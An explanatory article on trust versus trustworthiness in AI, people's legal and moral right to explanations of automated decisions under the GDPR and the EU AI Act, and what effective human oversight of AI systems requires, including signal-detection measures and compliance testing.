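An explanation that reveals a problem should lower trust. For example, a manager who learns that a ranking depends on race should trust it less. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, distinguishes between using explanations to identify correct predictions and using them to identify predictions that people should not trust. An experiment that measures only whether average trust rose would count some useful explanations as failures.

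In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) defend a narrower version of the claim that explainability fosters trust. They connect trust with relying on a system without monitoring it. On their account, an explanation fosters trust when it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and thereby leads the person to rely on it in this way. An explanation that exposes a fault does neither, so their version is compatible with the experiments that count against the general claim.

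### Why engineers should aim at trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues recommend that engineers give priority to trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it meets two conditions:

1. The system works properly in that context.
2. The person would be justified in believing this if they came to believe it.

A system can be trustworthy even if a person doesn't believe it is. For example, an elderly driver may distrust a trustworthy navigation system. A judge may also trust an untrustworthy, racist risk-assessment system.

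The second condition makes trustworthiness depend on the person as well as the system. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Accurate explanations can give the oncologist grounds for believing that the system works properly. Kästner and colleagues call this a theoretical point, because psychology cannot settle whether a belief is justified. That is true, but only an experiment can show whether a particular explanation gives oncologists the understanding they need.

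The paper gives practical, moral and long-term reasons for this priority. Designers have more control over how a system works than over users' attitudes, which also depend on advertising, past experience and other people's opinions. An untrustworthy system will either lose people's trust or keep it undeservedly, and the results could be devastating. People who trust a system that works badly are likely to be disappointed, whereas a good system can earn more trust over time.

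The moral argument is strongest for systems that people must use or submit to, such as those used in court. It is weaker where people can refuse, because a trustworthy diagnostic system does no good if doctors ignore it. Kästner and colleagues accept that trust matters too, and would ideally have it alongside trustworthiness. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, insisting only that it can mean more than meeting the written specification. For example, a hiring system must be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

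### How people judge trustworthiness

People cannot observe directly whether a system deserves trust, so they have to infer it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in a trustworthiness assessment model, which builds on psychological theories of how people judge each other. People may conclude, for example, that a talkative person in colourful clothes is extraverted. Users likewise judge a system by cues such as accuracy figures, the look of the interface, a certification label or an explanation.

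How closely their judgement matches the system's actual trustworthiness depends on four things:

- **Relevance:** The cue must indicate something about the system's trustworthiness. A human-like appearance can increase trust, but designers can give it to any system, however bad.
- **Availability:** People must have access to the cue. The quality of the training data is often relevant, but users may have no information about it.
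- **Detection:** People must notice the cue, which they may not do if it is behind an inconspicuous link or they are short of time.
- **Utilisation:** People must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Laypeople seem to be influenced more by a few experiences of their own than by large-scale tests.

An explanation can fail in each of these respects. If it misdescribes how the system ranked April, it is a poor guide to whether the system is fair. Even if it is accurate, the employer might keep it from her, or she might overlook it. She might also read it and mistake a plausible reason for proof that she was treated fairly.

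People also rely on each other's judgements. Developers publish test results, certification bodies issue labels, and colleagues recommend or criticise a system. These "secondary cues", as Schlicker and colleagues call them, save time and help people who lack the expertise to examine a system themselves, but they can also spread mistakes. A developer might report only overall accuracy and leave out measures a certifier needs. The paper's example of deliberate deception is the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

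In this model, actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system meets a person's own standards for a task. Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want a system to identify melanoma with at least 90 per cent accuracy. If it achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, it is trustworthy for the first patient but not for the second, and in this case it makes sense for trustworthiness to depend on the person.

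In other cases it is harder to accept. Schlicker and colleagues say that people can increase a system's actual trustworthiness by lowering their standards. A hiring system that discriminates could then be trustworthy for an employer who cares only about speed. The definition by Kästner and colleagues avoids this, because a hiring system that discriminates doesn't work properly. Schlicker and colleagues point out that standards aren't arbitrary, since culture, law and public debate influence them, but an individual can still have bad ones.

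The conceptual model combines findings from many earlier studies, but the paper does not report an experiment that tests it as a whole.

### Experiments on reactions to explanations

Some of the group's experiments examine how people react to information about automated decisions. In *Spare me the details*, a study funded by the German research ministry, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) showed 124 participants a video of an automated job interview. Participants received process information, process justification, both or neither. Process information tells applicants what will happen, for example that the system will use what they say and how they say it. Process justification tells them why the procedure is a good idea and what the employer can infer from it.

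The researchers measured several applicant reactions and tested whether these reactions explained the effects of the information. Justification worked better than process information, which suggests that the content of an explanation matters more than the amount of detail. The result does not show that participants understood the system better or that their reactions were appropriate, since an employer could offer an appealing justification for a bad system.

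Langer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants who received additional information about an automated selection system found it more transparent but accepted it less. In a 2021 study of automated scheduling in healthcare, led by Nadine Schlicker, healthcare professionals considered the decisions no more or less just when given an explanation. Kästner and colleagues, who report this result, count it as only indirect evidence against the trust hypothesis, because perceived justice is related to trust but not the same thing.

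These outcomes are people's impressions of a system. To find out whether explanations improve reliance, researchers would have to show people both correct and incorrect outputs and measure how often they follow the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. An explanation that makes people accept more outputs of both kinds might improve their impression of the system while making their decisions worse.

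Reactions to a video or an imagined decision may also differ from reactions in real use. Participants in the interview study watched an automated interview with no job at stake. Langer and colleagues warn that laboratory results may not hold in the field, where stress, workload and time pressure can change what people learn from an explanation. Kizilcec found that explanatory information affected perceived fairness only when the result violated people's expectations, so a study in which nobody is rejected could underestimate how much an explanation would matter to April.

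Experience could change the results. According to Schlicker and colleagues, daily use may teach people which cues to look for, or it may make them less attentive. Early errors seem to influence people's judgement more than later ones. Hospital staff who work under an automated rota for months can compare its explanations with the shifts they get, so their view of its fairness may depend much less on the explanation they read at the start.

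## Do people have a right to an explanation, and what does effective human oversight require?

Two European laws give people a right to an explanation of some decisions that machines make or help to make. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a right that also covers decisions people make based on the output of certain AI systems. Which law April, the rejected job applicant, can rely on depends largely on what Herbert, the human resources manager, did with the system's ranking.

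### What the GDPR grants

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, state their own view and demand that a human intervene.

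Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, so lawyers disputed for years whether people had a right to one.

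A human check can take a decision outside Article 22, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. If Herbert reviews the ranking and makes up his own mind, April loses the protection of that article. According to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a token check does not count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice limited this way out. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone whom a lender then refused a loan. The applicant asked how the score was calculated. SCHUFA described its method in outline, kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to tell the applicant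 how the score was calculated, and the lender did not have that information. By the same reasoning, a hiring system's score might count as the decision if Herbert almost always follows it, although the Court ruled only on credit scoring.

The Court settled much of the dispute about explanations in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from their data to the result. The person must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision, so a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

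The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This would help April improve her next application. But if she learned that two more years of management experience would have got her an interview, she still would not know whether her gender had also counted against her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 partly closes the gap left by the human check, because it covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases on the system's output. Herbert's involvement therefore does not remove the right to an explanation. The table compares the two laws, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

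| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the organisation processes | An affected person who considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse |
| Whom they ask | The organisation responsible for the processing | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects |
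| What they receive | Meaningful information about the logic involved | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

Annex III includes systems for hiring, education and credit scoring. The right to an explanation in Article 86 excludes one Annex III category, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the right is therefore likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

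It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Austria's social affairs ministry gave that date for Article 86 in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium (2025)). Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since August 2026.

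Article 86 may not benefit many people yet, because the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption would let a private employer keep an unchanged hiring system for years without owing April an explanation under Article 86. Her GDPR rights do not depend on these dates. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they were still under negotiation.

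### The moral right and explainability audits

The group's legal work on explanations includes a 2019 article by Andreas Sesing and Kevin Baum on the requirements for explaining machine-aided decisions. It appeared before both judgments and before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) proposed that auditors check how well systems explain themselves. Users and affected people could then learn from a certificate that a system meets a certain standard.

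Their audit would combine four perspectives. On the technical side, an auditor would ask whether the system can explain itself, whether its explanations match what it does and whether they adapt to different people. If the designers gave up some explainability for accuracy, they would have to justify it. A psychologist would test whether explanations help the intended people and whether the system is designed to manipulate them, since a company may prefer persuasive explanations to informative ones. A lawyer would check compliance with data protection and other law. On the ethical side, an auditor would ask whether the information allows people to take responsibility, detect discrimination and exercise a moral right to explanation.

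That moral right entitles people to explanations that let them contest decisions based on a system's recommendations. It is broader than either legal right because it does not depend on full automation or on a list of high-risk uses. The paper argues for it only briefly, on the grounds that people often can no longer trace how a decision about them was made. Still, whether an explanation lets people contest a decision is a good test, because it rules out an explanation that is true and easy to follow but gives April nothing to object to. The European consumer organisation BEUC asks for the same standard under Article 86 in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), and the Court adopted a similar one for the GDPR in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

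The paper's legal analysis is out of date. It states that Article 22 adds no requirements once a human checks a decision for correctness and plausibility. Since the SCHUFA judgment, lawyers also have to ask whether an earlier score already counts as the decision. The paper also discusses a proposed version of the AI Act that did not contain the right to an explanation now in Article 86.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

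An explanation to April comes after the decision, whereas human oversight is meant to prevent the harm. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act does not define "effectively". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. TRR 248 helped to fund the paper, which brings together the same disciplines as the centre's project E7. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that.

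The overseer needs causal power, the power to change what the system does or what follows from it. Someone whose stop button does not work lacks this power, however alert they are. How much power is enough depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need an emergency stop, while someone overseeing university admissions may only need the ability to disregard a recommendation and report the problem.

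Overseers also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it. Herbert lacks this if he sees only April's low score and not what produced it. The knowledge need not be perfect, and it is not always technical. An overseer may have to know about social norms to recognise an unfair output.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the work so uneventful that their mind inevitably wanders. In that case, whoever designed the job is mostly responsible for the failure.

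Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A racist overseeing an admissions system could have all the relevant power and knowledge and use them to override high rankings for people of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. The racist overseer is responsible but not effective. Herbert, who has only a score to go on, is neither, which agrees with the group's earlier argument about the responsibility gap. Several parties can share responsibility, including the overseer and the company that deploys the system. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this moral definition in law, where "responsibility" has several meanings.

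The conditions are deliberately vague because settings differ. But if "sufficient" knowledge means whatever it takes to avert the risk, the definition is nearly true by stipulation, and if it means less, an overseer could meet all four conditions and still miss most errors.

Explanations mainly help with epistemic access. In the paper's overview of 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, making a system understandable supports only that condition, whereas training can support all four. Better explanations would not repair the stop button, keep the fleet monitor awake or change the racist's attitudes. Some of the other factors can both help and hinder oversight. Overseers may pay closer attention if they have to justify their actions, but they may let errors pass if they have to file a report each time they override the system.

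### How well people oversee machines

Critics doubt that people can provide effective oversight at all. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can perform the functions these policies assign to them. People often rely too much on automated outputs, a tendency known as automation bias, and the better a system usually works, the less reason they have to keep checking it. In other cases they trust their own judgement too much and override correct outputs. Green and others fear that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look legitimate. Ironically, organisations often introduce a system to improve on human judgement and then rely on human judgement to catch its mistakes.

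*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with assistance. Because this is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses, it does not show that the clinicians did worse with the AI than without it.

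Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but reply that nobody should abandon oversight before it is clear what effective oversight is. They point to studies in which people did catch a system's errors, and to designs that divide the work between people and machines better. In one design, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This design has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Another option is to have people judge a case before they see the output, which seems to reduce its influence on them, though users like such systems less.

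This answers the claim that oversight cannot work, but it does not meet Green's practical demand that an organisation show that its overseers can do the job before relying on them. The four conditions suggest what the organisation would have to show.

### Measuring Article 14 against the conditions

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stop the system. For certain biometric systems, two competent people must normally confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

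Sterz and colleagues find most parts of their definition in this list. Overriding and stopping require causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpreting require epistemic access. The list has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the law deals with actions, though heavy penalties give companies a reason to comply.

They criticize the list for having little structure. It places a concrete stop button beside a vague demand for understanding. It names automation bias but not exhaustion, lack of motivation or other biases. It requires overseers to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. Herbert could hardly spot a ranking based on a wrongly scanned CV without seeing that input. Courts will have to decide case by case what "effectively" means. Philip Meinel, a lawyer who co-wrote the paper, also published a criticism of Article 14 with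 Sven Hetmank in 2024.

The Digital Omnibus postpones Article 14 along with the other high-risk rules. It also allows the Commission to limit how the article applies to AI in certain regulated products, if existing product law protects people at least as well.

### Oversight as signal detection

In a 2024 article in *Minds and Machines*, Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs. They propose measuring this part of an overseer's performance with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error).

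Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer catches 80 per cent of the wrong decisions and flags 10 per cent of the correct ones. She finds 40 errors, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. The other rows of the table vary her response bias or sensitivity, using the theory's standard model. All the numbers are invented.

| Overseer | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Wrong decisions if she reverses all she flags |
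|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (80% and 10%) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Same sensitivity, flags more readily (90% and 20%) | 45 | 5 | 190 | 195 |
| Same sensitivity, flags less readily (50% and 1.7%) | 25 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Higher sensitivity (90% and 10%) | 45 | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A high detection rate can be misleading, as the last column shows. Without any oversight there would be 50 wrong decisions. An overseer who catches four errors in five would more than double that number if she reversed everything she flagged, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. A flag should therefore usually lead to a closer look. The reluctant overseer reduces the total, but she lets half the errors through, which may be unacceptable if they are missed cancers or cases of discrimination.

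The distinction also helps to assess explanations. An explanation that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to find more errors but also to raise more false alarms. A useful one raises sensitivity, so that they find more errors at the same rate of false alarms. The duty to file a report after each override, by contrast, might change only how readily people flag errors.

Unfairness is harder to analyse in this way, because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. An employer could require equal selection rates for men and women, or equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. An output flagged as unfair might be a real error under one standard and a false alarm under the other.

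### Why compliance is hard to test

Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches, one of which is a checklist. An auditor could check that the overseer has been trained, has been warned about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could tick every box while its overseers missed most errors. The list could also grow without end, for example with rules on overseers' skills or shift lengths.

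The alternative is to test how well overseers perform. They would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed and corrected faulty outputs. Such tests could also compare different explanations or job designs. They are expensive and require expertise in studying human behaviour, and their results may not generalise to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them after it updates the system or changes its staff.

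Langer and colleagues favour combining methods, for example using a checklist first and then an experiment if the checklist results are unclear. Even an experiment requires agreement on what the overseer should have caught, which is often missing for fairness. Without concrete standards, small companies may hesitate to use AI at all, while others could defend almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

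The European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for those standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, contracts, if anything, will settle whether a human fallback is real.
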